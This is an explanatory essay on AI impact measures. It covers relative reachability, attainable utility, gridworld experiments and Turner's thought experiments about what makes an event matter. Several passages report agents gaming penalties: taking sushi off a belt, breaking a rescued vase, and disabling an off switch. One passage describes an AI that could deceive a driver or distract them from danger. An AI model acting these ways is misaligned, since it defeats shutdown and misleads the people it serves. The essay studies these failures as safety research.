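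The same arithmetic gives 0.75 for breaking both vases. In general, if the states record only which vases are broken, breaking k of them scores 1 − 1/2ᵏ, however many there are. Three broken vases score 0.875 and ten score 0.999. The score rises with the damage, but each further vase adds less than the one before, even though the average weights every state equally. An agent that has already broken nine vases adds less than a thousandth to its score by breaking the tenth.

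Discounting also makes repairable damage count. Krakovna explained on AXRP that an agent that breaks a vase it can mend still makes the intact states harder to reach, because mending takes time. With one vase, a γ of 0.9 and a repair that takes five steps, breaking the vase scores about 0.2, compared with 0.5 if the damage were permanent.

### Sushi, a box and an off switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. They compared it with unreachability and with Turner's alternative, attainable utility, which looks at how well the agent can score on a set of reward functions. They combined each measure with three baselines: the room's starting state, inaction from the beginning, and stepwise inaction, in which the agent skips only its latest action. Each agent learned over 10,000 attempts. An agent scored 1 if it behaved as the researchers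 wanted and 0 if it did what they were worried about.

In one room, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent ends up on the other side of the box either way and can't restore the exact starting position, so unreachability gave both routes the maximum penalty. Agents trained with it scored 0, as did agents with no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility brought the score close to 1 with every baseline, because a box stuck in a corner rules out many more states than one the agent can still move.

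Another room contains a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. When the researchers added a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting state as the baseline, the score fell to 0. Eating the sushi puts every state that contains it out of reach, so the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Both inaction baselines solved this problem because they compare the outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the human eats the sushi in that case too.

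The inaction baseline caused a problem in a third room, where the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it along until it broke. With discounted relative reachability, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, and states with a broken vase take a few more steps to reach once the vase has been rescued, so the rescue carried a small continuing penalty. The stepwise baseline removed this incentive because, as soon as the vase was off the belt, the baseline became a world in which it stayed off.

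A final test gave the agent a chance to disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents whose penalty counted only losses disabled the switch. Staying on gave them more options, which their penalty did not count. Agents penalised for gains as well as losses left the switch alone, but such a penalty can also discourage improvements that people would welcome. Researchers still differ on whether to penalise gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility, which counts changes in both directions, and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the AI is running.

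These experiments show that a formula without preferences can produce careful behaviour in a small room, but the researchers used preferences to set it up. Each room had a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represented what the designer wanted. For every combination of room and penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the scale, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best performance. They also had a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. Designers of an AI for a hospital or a power grid would have neither such a performance function nor a perfect simulator.

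By 2021 Krakovna had changed her mind about the baseline. She described to AXRP an agent that has to leave the house to buy food. Once it opens the door, the stepwise baseline is a world with an open door, so the agent would incur a penalty for closing it, even though leaving it open might let in the wind or a burglar. She now preferred something closer to the original inaction baseline. She thought the test with the rescued vase mainly exposed a badly designed reward, which the agent got for rescuing the vase but not for keeping it whole. She still had no general rule for which effects an agent should undo. It should close the door, but if it cures cancer it should not undo the longer lives that follow. She thought that telling these cases apart might take information about human preferences, in which case the baseline would depend on human values.

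### Stars and paint

Even with a perfect baseline, relative reachability can rank events in a strange order. In a 2019 online discussion, Turner gave two examples to Krakovna and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

One version of the jumbled stars example gives a person two choices. Choice A rotates a large, forever unreachable shell of the observable universe by 180 degrees. Choice B ruins the planet, apart from what the person needs to survive. Relative reachability gives A the highest possible impact score, because every state that inaction would have left within reach has the shell in its original position. B scores lower because it leaves some of those states within reach, namely the ones in which the planet is in ruins, even though almost anyone would say that B is the bigger deal.

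In Turner's other example, someone in a room can have part of a wall painted yellow, but only now, and she knows of no way to remove the paint within any period that matters. She can also ravage her surroundings at any time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the room and its surroundings can be in 100 states with the wall white, 80 with the surroundings intact and 20 with them ravaged, and in another 100 with the wall yellow. If she does nothing, she can reach all 100 white-walled states. Painting the wall puts all of them out of reach and scores 100/200, or 0.5. Ravaging the surroundings puts only the 80 intact ones out of reach and scores 80/200, or 0.4. However thorough the destruction, it scores less than painting as long as she can still reach one ravaged state.

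Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than to others. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes relative reachability as protecting access to "desirable states", although the 2018 formula treats all states alike. But weights alone can't put Turner's examples in the right order. The paint rules out all 100 white-walled states and the destruction rules out only 80 of them, so the paint will score higher whatever positive weights the designer chooses.

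Leaving the colour of the wall out of the description does work. Only 100 states then remain, painting the wall scores 0, and the destruction scores 0.8. The omission is harmless if nobody cares about the colour, but if the wall carries a fresco, painting over it also scores 0.

For large environments, Krakovna and colleagues define a version that gives an agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to z. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is that state's distance from z. If δ is tiny for two rooms that differ only in wall colour, the result is almost the same as leaving the colour out. The designer again has to decide which differences are tiny.

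Perhaps the AI's own picture of the world could determine which changes count as large. Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on TurnTrout's essay, doubted that any real agent would find the rotated stars a huge change, because it would have to compare complete physical descriptions of the universe, which agents don't do. A useful agent has a simplified picture of the world that leaves out the air molecules it displaces as it moves. If it might have to kill people to reach its goal, its picture will give people a lot of weight, and Meneghin thought this would provide a useful impact measure without extra work. This is plausible for an AI that sees people as a serious obstacle. It helps less with ordinary side effects, because an AI's picture of the world contains what matters for its own goal. A robot that only has to carry a box across a room needs to know where the vase is, but not whether it is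 broken.

### Goals or states

Turner thought the examples showed that access to states was the wrong thing to measure. People care about an event when it changes how well they can get what they want, and access to a state matters only as far as it helps them do that. Outside a gridworld, relative reachability would need a way to turn an AI's observations into states of the world, a distance between those states, and weights for the ones that matter. Turner argued that a measure based on attainable utility could do without all of these, because it needs only a model of what the AI will observe and some goals defined over those observations. The goals could even be arbitrary. If one goal is to see as few yellow pixels as possible, the AI can look at another part of the room, so a painted wall hardly changes how well it can achieve that goal.

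Shah thought the two methods were much closer than this. He distinguished Turner's theory, which concerns a person's actual goals, from the training method, which has to use stand-ins because nobody can write those goals down. Turner's verdict that a ruined planet is worse than rotated stars relies on what a person with ordinary values wants. Relative reachability doesn't have that information, so the comparison is uneven. Arbitrary goals over pixels make a fairer test, but Turner reasoned about them without reporting an experiment.

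Shah thinks two changes would give relative reachability most of the same benefits. One is to penalise gains in reachability as well as losses, which would discourage an AI from acquiring the means to do almost anything. Turner replied that someone who already accepts his theory could explain relative reachability's successes afterwards, but could not use the theory to predict what relative reachability would do. The painted wall example supports Turner on this point. Penalising gains also counts the 100 yellow-walled states that the paint opens up, so the paint's score rises from 0.5 to 1, while the score for the destruction stays at 0.4.

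Shah's other change deals with the wall. He agreed that a penalty based on goals would treat ordinary irreversible acts more leniently, since each goal depends on only a few aspects of the world. But a designer can get the same leniency by describing states in terms of features and measuring access to one feature at a time. Suppose there are ten features with two values each, and one feature describes the wall while nine describe the surroundings. The paint rules out one of the 20 values and scores 0.05, while the destruction rules out nine and scores 0.45. This ranks the events correctly without anyone stating that walls are unimportant. But if the designer lists nine features of the wall and one of the surroundings, the paint scores 0.45 and the destruction scores 0.05.

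### Green and blue vases

Krakovna then argued that both measures depend on how the designer describes the world. The exact physical states, down to the quarks, determine what the AI observes, such as the pixels of a camera image. The designer or the AI then groups observations that count as the same state, and may break these states down into features. The impact measure uses these groups, so its score could change if the observations were grouped differently.

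A measure can't reasonably be expected to give the same score under every grouping, because one grouping puts all observations into a single state, where nothing can change and every action scores 0. Krakovna therefore considered only groupings that are consistent with the true reward, the score that captures what people really want. These groupings must separate any two situations that differ in true reward. Among them, she picked out the coarsest, which ignores all other differences.

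Suppose that people care whether there is a vase in the room and don't care about its colour. The coarsest suitable description has two states, "vase" and "no vase". A finer one has three: "green vase", "blue vase" and "no vase". The room contains a green vase, which the agent can permanently paint blue or smash. With γ equal to 1, relative reachability gives these scores:

| Action | Two states | Three states | Three states, with "green or blue" as one target |
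|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the vase blue | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Smash the vase | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Under the finer description, painting the vase becomes an impact because "green vase" is now a separate state that the agent can't get back to. Krakovna pointed out that relative reachability can avoid this by measuring access to sets of states. If "green or blue" counts as one target, both scores return to their earlier values. But the designer has to know that these two states belong together, and that knowledge comes from the coarse description.

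The same thing happens with attainable utility. A goal defined over the two coarse states might give 1 point for a vase and 0 for no vase. If the designer then divides the vase state into green and blue, both colours score 1 point, so painting the vase still doesn't change the score. But if the designer starts from the three fine states and generates goals at random, one may give 1 point for a green vase and 0 for a blue one. Painting a green vase blue would then ruin the agent's prospects of scoring on that goal. Krakovna concluded that either measure is independent of the description only if the designer defines it over the coarsest grouping of states consistent with the true reward.

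To find that grouping, a designer has to know which differences affect the true reward. She doesn't have to know whether people prefer vases to empty tables, but she must know that they care about vases and not about their colour. This is less than a full account of human values, but a value-neutral definition can't include even this much. The right grouping also varies between people. If the vase's owner loves its green glaze, a grouping that ignores colour is wrong for her. A grouping that suits several people has to separate any two situations whose difference matters to at least one of them.

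A designer who knows nothing about the true reward could still choose the most detailed description available, which preserves every difference that anyone might care about. Turner's examples show what relative reachability does with such a description. Krakovna expected arbitrary goals to run into a similar problem, because most of them would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Limiting what the AI can perceive would remove much of this detail, but it might also prevent the AI from detecting a poisonous gas in the room. In the essay, TurnTrout rules out absurdly coarse descriptions and accepts any that can represent what a person cares about. This is enough to explain why events matter to someone whose goals are given, but it doesn't help to choose goals for a neutral penalty.

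Krakovna later said on the AXRP podcast that designers could let human preferences determine the representation, the weights, or both. She was unsure how much easier this would be than learning human values in general.

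## Robots that value pebbles, and an asteroid strike

Another way to define impact is to start from agents and consider which events would matter to them. Turner tries this in the second essay of *Reframing Impact*, describing three imaginary events and asking readers to judge how big a deal each one is, both as themselves and as an alien robot with very different values.

The robot, XYZ, is a Pebblehoarder from the planet Pebblia, and collections of pebbles have moral value for it. One day every pebble turns into a block of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless. Unless XYZ realises it can make more pebbles, it has lost everything it cared about. Turner compares its despair to a human's on seeing the Earth shatter. A human would hardly care about the pebbles themselves. Even a human living on Pebblia would mostly worry about relations between humans and Pebblehoarders afterwards.

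In the next event, people on Earth learn that someone is torturing humans on a faraway planet called Iniron. Most people would want to help, even though the news makes no difference to their daily lives. XYZ wouldn't care, because no pebbles are at stake. If XYZ lived on Iniron, it would consider only how the torture might affect its own plans.

In the last event, an asteroid hits the Earth.

Turner based the aliens on a story by Yudkowsky, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008), about a species that lives to build pebble heaps of the correct size and scatter the incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a size correct, but they approve of 23 and 29 and reject 8 and 91, so a reader can infer that they like prime numbers. Two of their countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which multiply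 to 1,957. The Pebblesorters are sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise the correct heaps at a glance, much as some people expect a superintelligent AI to discover human morality by itself. Turner made the aliens robots to emphasise how pointless their concerns look to humans.

### Four points of view

Turner asks how much the asteroid matters to a human and to XYZ, each of whom might be on Earth or on Pebblia. One reader complained that the essay doesn't make clear what the asteroid does, so we assume that it kills every human and destroys every robot on the planet.

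| Who is judging | On Earth | On Pebblia |
|---|---|---|
| A human | A big deal: she dies, and so does everyone around her | A big deal: she survives but loses her home planet and its people |
| XYZ | A big deal: it can't hoard pebbles once it has been destroyed | Not a big deal: its pebbles are safe |

The human and XYZ agree that the asteroid matters if they are both on Earth, because it ends whatever either of them was trying to do. They disagree if they are both on Pebblia, because only the human cares about the Earth. The grid separates value impact, which an event has only for agents with certain goals, from objective impact, which it has for agents in general. The obsidian has value impact for Pebblehoarders, and the news from Iniron has value impact for humans. The asteroid has objective impact for everyone on Earth and value impact for humans wherever they are.

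Turner writes this as a sum, "impact = value impact + objective impact", though he doesn't assign a number to either part in the essay. A promotion has both, since the employee may have always wanted the new position, and she can spend the extra salary on almost anything. Being locked up has objective impact, and it also has value impact because a prisoner may particularly miss her family. The torture on Iniron has only value impact for people on Earth, but for the victims it probably has objective impact too, because a Pebblehoarder in the same cell couldn't collect any pebbles, even if confinement is far from the worst thing about torture.

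The distinction concerns how many kinds of agent an event matters to, and an event can matter enormously to just one kind. For example, many parents would give up all their savings, which are useful for almost any goal, to save a child whom XYZ wouldn't miss. So the distinction doesn't imply, as one reader thought, that keeping one's life and freedom is more important than getting the particular things one wants.

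### Why a human and a Pebblehoarder can agree

Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters believe the only justified reason to eat is to sort pebbles, and the only justified reason to take part in the economy is to sort them efficiently. They can't do much sorting without food or trade, so a famine would alarm them as much as it would alarm humans, even if it left every heap of pebbles intact.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises this observation. It holds that intelligent agents with very different goals will probably pursue some of the same things, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of money, which helps with many goals, and physical restraint, which makes most goals harder to achieve.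 Death is the extreme case, because it leaves an agent with no options.

Turner found this kind of agreement surprising. AI alignment researchers are used to the idea that no argument would persuade every possible mind, so they might not expect anything to matter to almost all agents. But the agreement is narrow. If a human and XYZ were locked in the same room, they would agree that the key was important but disagree about what to do once they got out.

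This narrow agreement could be enough for a neutral impact measure. To predict that locking people up would have a large objective impact, an AI would need to know that humans exist and that they can't do much from inside a cell. These are facts about the world, not judgements about what is good.

However, a penalty on objective impact alone would not cover some of the things people care about most. If the Pebblehoarders built an AI with such a penalty, it could turn all their pebbles into obsidian without penalty, unless they also used pebbles as money or building material. The same is true of the grandmother's vase, whose loss matters a great deal to its owner but hardly affects what she can do. This limit can also be welcome, because it leaves an AI free to do some things people like. One reader of Turner's essays suggested that an AI which avoided changing anyone's power would still make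 a good television show, because a show doesn't much affect what people are able to do.

### Agents in the same position

An objective impact can matter in one place and not in others. Someone who finds $100 is better able to achieve almost any goal she might have, but her luck makes no difference to the rest of the universe. Another reader pointed out that the cash would be useless even to her on Pebblia if everyone there traded in pebbles, and Turner agreed that the importance of resources depends heavily on context.

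A later essay in the series adds the example of the sun exploding as a supernova, which Turner admits it can't do. Being on Earth would then matter to "almost any agent in your shoes", while an alien asleep on a distant planet could ignore the explosion. Impact also depends on expectations. People feel no impact when the sun goes on shining because they have always expected it to, but if they had grown up expecting it to explode, they would think it a very big deal to learn that it wouldn't.

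An agent's body is also part of its position. In Turner's example, an ocean floods a forest, which makes survival harder for deer and easier for fish. Both have the same goal, so goals can't explain the difference. Similarly, XYZ isn't quite in a human's position even when it stands beside her. If the air disappeared, she would suffocate, but a robot that doesn't breathe could keep collecting pebbles.

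A cleaner test of objective impact would therefore keep one agent's body, abilities and surroundings fixed and change only its goal. In a Markov decision process, this means keeping the agent in one state and varying the reward function. An event has objective impact if it changes the optimal value for nearly all of these reward functions. Turner's formal work on power develops this idea by averaging over goals.

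The test can be applied without knowing what the agent wants, but someone has to choose the agent. If an AI's plan would flood the forest, its designers must decide whether it should consider the deer, the fish or only the people who live nearby. They can use biology to predict which animals would drown, but they still have to decide which ones count. A designer who counts only humans has made a judgement about whose abilities matter, even if she has assumed nothing about what humans want.

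### Agents that would not mind the asteroid

An agent that values every outcome equally has no reason to care about the asteroid, even if the agent is on Earth. Turner accepts this exception but sets such agents aside as contrived. Humans don't value every outcome equally, and they are unlikely to meet or build an agent that does, since it wouldn't do much.

Turner also says that these agents are rare in a technical sense. Suppose a goal gives each of three possible outcomes its own random score between 0 and 1. The probability that all three scores are exactly equal is zero. Turner's later post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* develops a formal theory with random goals of this sort. In 2023, however, Turner added a note calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because it gives an unrealistic picture of how rewards work in training.

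Leaving out completely indifferent agents seems harmless, and it doesn't favour one set of human values over another. But some agents with strong preferences wouldn't mind the asteroid either. Someone who only wants to own a perpetual-motion machine will never get one, with or without an asteroid. A mother who has sent her children to Pebblia, and can do nothing more for them, may care about their future more than anything. If they never learn of her death, and she was never going to see them again, it wouldn't make their future worse.

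The asteroid might even help a robot whose only goal was to stop working permanently. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar result for their formula, in which an agent's power depends on the goals one considers. If the only goal considered is to be in a particular dead end, being there gives the agent the most power possible.

Death still matters for most goals, because they take time and effort. Even a guided missile, which destroys itself when it succeeds, has to survive until it reaches its target. But these agents show that "whatever its goals" is too strong, so objective impact has to mean importance for most or nearly all goals. Someone then has to decide which goals to include and how much each one counts.

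### Events that matter to half of all goals

A reader of Turner's essay doubted that value impact and objective impact were robustly distinct, since the essay gave no general way to tell them apart. Turner took the reader to be asking where to draw the line for events that matter to about 50% of agents, or 10%, or 0.01%. Turner declined to draw an exact line, arguing that any natural event would matter either to very few agents or to almost all of them. The exceptions would be bizarre, such as a device that shuts down every agent whose goal is encoded as a string starting with 0.

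This works for the events in Turner's essay. Hardly any goals depend on whether one planet's pebbles are made of obsidian, but almost all depend on staying alive. Many ordinary events, though, fall in between. Suppose a metre of snow falls overnight on a mountain village. A villager who wants to ski is better off, one who wants to cycle is worse off, and one who wants to stay in and read is about as well off as before. Similarly, if the pound falls, someone with savings in pounds loses out if she wants to retire to Spain, but gains if she wants to sell her pottery to Spanish tourists.

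Elsewhere Turner described a maze that produces the 50% case exactly. Half of the possible destinations are behind a one-way door on the left, and the other half are behind a one-way door on the right. Whichever door an agent takes, it can no longer reach half of the places it might have wanted to go.

Such trade-offs are common. Turner borrows the economic term "opportunity cost" for any action that makes an agent more able to achieve one goal but less able to achieve another. Turner proved that, in simple models with a finite number of states, opportunity costs exist whenever an agent has a real choice about its future. The theorem makes it hard to dismiss events with mixed effects as rare exceptions, though it doesn't imply that the typical choice affects half of all goals.

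Even Turner's examples are hard to classify. The traffic jam sounds like value impact, since it matters mainly to late commuters. But a reader who worked through the exercise thought the jam was bad for most agents stuck in it, whatever they wanted, because almost everyone in a car is trying to get somewhere. Both descriptions seem reasonable. They differ in whether the drivers' wish to be somewhere else counts as part of their goals or part of their situation.

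An event can also help some goals and hurt others. Suppose it improves an agent's prospects by 10 points for half of all goals and worsens them by 10 points for the other half. It seems to have a large objective impact because it matters for every goal, but agents with different goals would disagree about whether to prevent it. The average change is 0 if a designer lets gains and losses cancel out, and 10 if she counts only their size. She has to choose between these results, and she can't decide which to use just from knowing that the event matters to everyone.

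The proportion depends on how she lists the goals. If she lists nine kinds of skiing and one kind of cycling, the snow helps 90% of the goals. If she lists nine kinds of cycling and one of skiing, it helps 10%. The list matters much less for death, because death stops people from both skiing and cycling. Turner's reply is therefore right about the most extreme events but wrong about many ordinary ones.

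That may be good enough if designers mainly want to stop an AI from killing or imprisoning people, since almost any threshold will catch those events. If they also want it to be careful about everyday side effects, such as those of a dam that helps farmers but ruins a fishing village, what counts as an impact will often depend on the threshold and the list of goals.

### Whose intuitions

The thought experiments rely on readers' feelings about imaginary events, and Turner warned that some of the conclusions might hold only for people like Turner. Some people have no mental imagery, for example, and others might differ from Turner in ways that are harder to notice. In replies to comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, published two essays later in the series, Turner reported that the about 20 people who saw the first part of the series had shared the intuitions. That is a small group, and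 Turner doesn't say how they were chosen or exactly what they were asked.

Some commenters disagreed. A reader called Slider felt no impact when imagining a sudden end of the world, since life would go on as usual until everything stopped. Another reader imagined an alien planet that existed long ago, with just enough joy and suffering to cancel out, and then imagined learning that something had vaporised it. The news wouldn't change how good the reader thought the world was, or what the reader could do about it, but it still felt like a big deal. To Turner, it felt like only a new fact about the world.

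These disagreements matter for Turner's account of why people feel that events are important. At the end of the series, Turner put the probability that the account was correct at 95%. But a theory of how people feel has to explain the feelings of people who disagree with its author, so a reader who finds the vaporised planet impactful is weak evidence against it.

The claim that death matters for almost any goal doesn't depend on these feelings in the same way. No one can ask a Pebblehoarder how it feels, and readers who imagine being XYZ have to work out what an asteroid would do to its plans. They could do the same for an agent that has no feelings. Even if Slider feels nothing about the end of the world, it couldn't do anything afterward.

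## A cash bonus, a doctoral place and a lost option: impact on one particular agent

To say whether an event has objective impact, someone has to list many goals and set a threshold. Nobody needs a list to say how much the event matters to one agent with one goal. Turner proposed that people judge this by asking how the event changes their ability to get what they want. He calls the proposal attainable utility theory. According to it, the impact of an event on an agent is the change in how well that agent expects to be able to do by its own goal. Turner puts this in words, but it is easy to write as a difference:

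impact = E[u | after] − E[u | before]

Here u is the agent's own utility function. "Before" and "after" refer to the agent's beliefs before and after it learns of the event, and both expectations assume it follows the best plan it can find. The result is positive if the event is good news for the agent and negative if it is bad news.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman can spend Saturday hiking, buying groceries or relaxing at home. A hike is worth 12 points to her in dry weather and 2 in rain, and the chance of dry weather is 80%, so the expected value of a hike is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. Buying groceries is worth 6 and relaxing at home is worth 4.

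| News | Hike | Groceries | Home | Best | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | – |
| The chance of dry weather falls to 50% | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| A landslide closes the trail | – | 6 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| The shop closes | 10 | – | 4 | 10 | 0 |

She loses 4 points in the landslide rather than 10 because she can still go shopping. If she forgets about the shop at first, she will feel a loss of 6 and recover 2 points when she remembers it. Turner describes the same experience in *The Gears of Impact*, a later essay in the series, where a cancelled plan stops feeling bad once a person notices another that is nearly as good.

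One reader struggled to see how the theory wasn't a tautology. Turner agreed that it was, but said almost nobody writing about impact had acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. Still, the theory excludes some things that people call impact. Another reader, Slider, pointed out that a customer's address changes everything a taxi driver does next. If the driver has no preference between destinations, the address has zero impact under Turner's theory, because learning it leaves the driver able to do as well as before.

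The formula contains no particular agent's values, so it works just as well for a Pebblehoarder as for a human. But nobody can get a number from it without filling in u, which means assuming some agent's values. If the woman disliked hiking and gave it 3 points in any weather, for example, the landslide would have no impact on her.

### What people want

Specifying u is hard even for one person. When asked which sense of "want" the theory needs, Turner said he hadn't considered the matter at length and quoted a description of a University of Michigan study of rats. The researchers found separate brain circuits for wanting food and liking it. When they disabled the liking circuit, the rats ate as much as before but no longer licked their lips. When they disabled the wanting circuit, the rats still seemed to enjoy food but made little effort to get it.

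Turner imagined losing each circuit himself. Never liking anything again seemed terrible but not the worst possible loss, because he also had preferences about the world beyond his own enjoyment. Losing the ability to want seemed more like losing the ability to carry out plans. A utility function that measures enjoyment would rank these two losses differently from one that measures how the world turns out.

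People may not have a utility function, except in a trivial sense. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that maximising an objective was probably not a good model of human goals. Everyone does maximise a function that gives 1 to the exact history of the universe that occurs and 0 to every other, but that function is useless for measuring impact. Each event that happens makes the actual history more probable, so nothing that ever happened to anyone would count as a loss.

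### A $100 note and a place at Berkeley

Even with u fixed, the result depends on the agent's position, including what she already has. Finding $100 in the street may be a very big deal to someone who is $80 short of the train fare to her sister's wedding, but it hardly matters to someone with a million dollars in the bank. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who commented on TurnTrout's essay about world states, gave the example of a larger pile of money. If the pile is fifty steps away, the agent can reach it whether it lies to the left or the right. If it is on the moon, she cannot reach it, and moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to anyone on Earth.

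The agent's plans and friendships matter too. A commenter on Turner's essay about the Pebblehoarders described getting into a doctoral programme at UC Berkeley. The commenter didn't value being a student there for its own sake. The programme paid a stipend, which would help almost anyone, but its main attractions were the chance to learn more about AI alignment and spend time with friends in the Bay Area, both of which would take some effort.

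Suppose the commenter rates life without the doctoral place at 40. They rate life with it at 60 if the research and friendships work out, and at 45 if only the stipend does. With an 80% chance of success, the offer's impact is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 − 40 = 17. For a student who only wanted the stipend, the impact would be 5.

The 17 points can't be divided into 5 of objective impact and 12 of value impact, because the 12 depend on more than goals. Someone with exactly the same goals whose friends all lived in London would gain less than 17. The commenter's simpler example was a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for the shop GameStop. Like cash, the voucher is only a means to other things, but it is useless to people who don't want anything GameStop sells. The formula can handle both cases because it doesn't have to sort impacts into kinds. An AI using the formula would need to know who the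 commenter's friends are, where they live and how likely the commenter is to call them.

In Turner's view, the two kinds of impact are compatible. If Mary gets a raise and Bob tells her that he likes her, both are good for her. The unclear border between the two kinds is therefore less important for a theory of what matters to Mary, but it remains important for anyone who wants to penalise only objective impact.

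### A lost option

A reader of *The Gears of Impact* imagined being equally likely to host a meetup or go on a long bike ride, until something like a pandemic made one of them impossible. The reader thought the loss would have some personal impact but no objective impact. Turner disagreed, because confinement matters whatever a person's goals. Turner added that it may also have a narrower value impact, such as keeping someone from her family.

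The size of the loss depends on what the agent knows when she chooses. If the meetup and the ride are each certain to be worth 10, losing one has no impact. But suppose each is equally likely to turn out to be worth 15 or 5, independently of the other, and she can wait until the day to choose. She gets 15 unless both turn out badly, so she expects 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5. With only one option she expects 10, so the impact of losing the other is −2.5. Although she will only ever use one option, having a second is valuable because she can switch to it if the first turns out badly.

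The same reader described a sad person who has a 90% chance of moping and watching Netflix (worth 1 point), a 6% chance of texting an ex (worth −500) and a 4% chance of working (worth 10), and asked whether losing one of these options would be a big deal. If the person follows the best plan, losing the ability to text has no impact, because the person would work either way. But the person probably won't follow the best plan. Averaged over what the person is likely to do, the evening is worth 0.9 − 30 + 0.4 = −28.7 points. Without the phone, and with the other two options in the same proportion, it is worth about 1.4, so losing the option improves the person's prospects by about 30 points.

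Turner's account of how people feel impact leans towards the average, because he holds that the feeling depends on what people believe they will do. This is plausible psychology, but it would be a worrying rule for an AI. An AI following it would count confiscating the phone as a large benefit, and would favour removing any choice that people are likely to make badly. Calculating with the best plan avoids this problem but ignores how often people don't follow that plan. A designer who picks either method takes a position on how much the freedom to make mistakes is worth.

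### The event and the news of it

If impact is a change in what an agent expects, it happens when the agent learns of an event, which may be long after the event itself. Suppose a thief empties a woman's savings account on Monday and she finds out on Friday. The formula gives an impact of zero on Monday.

Turner accepts this as a description of feelings. He gives the example of someone in a maze whose only goal is to reach a grey tile. If the rules of the maze make the tile unreachable, the person feels a setback only after understanding the rules well enough to realise this. Slider adds that the person must also have believed before then that the tile was reachable. An event that everyone fully expects has no impact when it arrives, as Turner says of the sun continuing to shine. If workers have known for ten years that their factory will close, most of the impact on them came ten years ago,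 when they found out.

The result also depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. In *The Gears of Impact*, a robber walks into a bank. When the customers see the robber, they expect their prospects to be worse than before, but the robber's estimate of those prospects doesn't change. A reader objected that the customers could still do their business before the robbery, whatever the robber knew. Turner replied that he had imagined a robber who could predict the customers fairly accurately, and that the reader's version was plausible too.

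This matters a lot if an AI is supposed to keep people's attainable utility from falling. In a comment on Turner's essay, johnswentworth pointed out that an AI could keep people's expectations high by deceiving them. Turner added the example of a driver who is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff. Realising this would lower the driver's estimate of how well things can go, so a clever AI would distract the driver. Turner conceded that the formulas weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective for an AI.

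One repair is to keep the driver's goals but calculate the expectation from the facts, or from the AI's better information. The woman's loss then occurs on Monday, and the driver's prospects are bad before the cliff comes into view. But johnswentworth also objected to this, because some people sincerely believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, the facts don't determine which actions would preserve people's ability to make ghosts happy. Someone has to decide what those people would want if they knew the truth, and that is a judgement about their values.

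### A bonus and a crisis

Turner's argument against defining impact by the state of the world concerns ontology, meaning what someone thinks the world is made of. A theory based on world states would need a description of those states, which either changes when a person's ontology changes or stays the same. Turner argues that both possibilities conflict with how people feel.

If impact depended on how the world is described, people who were confused about what things are made of should also be confused about impact. Turner asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus twice, first while pretending that they have no idea what anything is made of but can still go about their day, and then in their usual state of mind. He predicts that the bonus will feel the same both times.

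Someone who reads a physics book and concludes that love can't exist, because there are only particles, may become deeply unsure what matters. Such a crisis about ontology shouldn't affect feelings of impact if the description stays fixed, but Turner, who had been through one two years earlier, vividly remembered not knowing what was a big deal. When it ended, his sense of impact returned to normal. His explanation is that a person who doubts whether anything has value no longer knows whether there is any utility to attain.

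The bonus example is good evidence that people don't judge impact by tracking particles. It is weaker evidence that they don't judge it by world states at all, because "I have $20,000 more in the bank" also describes the world, and a person can understand it without physics. A commenter called jollybard similarly objected that a new ontology doesn't make words like "cat" or "vase" meaningless, because people translate them into the new terms.

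The crisis is harder for a purely physical theory to explain. It suggests that judgements of impact depend on what people value, but they would also depend on this in a theory where people care about some states more than others. Turner anticipated this reply and called such a theory attainable utility "with extra steps".

Sotala doubted that most such crises reach people's real core values, which he suspected were things like feeling loved, safe and competent. People then rebuild their other concepts to serve those values. American law, for example, once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, since flying would be impossible if every landowner along a route could forbid it. If Sotala is right, a crisis unsettles a person's account of what matters more than it unsettles her values, so someone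 who has stopped believing that anything matters will probably still be upset by a broken leg.

All of this evidence comes from introspection, and the crisis is one person's memory. It supports a theory of why people feel that events are important, which is all Turner claimed for it at this stage, but it doesn't settle how to define impact for an AI. When Filan asked why a safety measure should begin with intuitions about impact, Turner replied that they were surprisingly clear and led to what people want from a low-impact AI. He said he would have worked from test cases if the intuitions had been misleading. But a safety measure has to work in cases like the thief and the cliff, where feelings arrive too late or can be manipulated.

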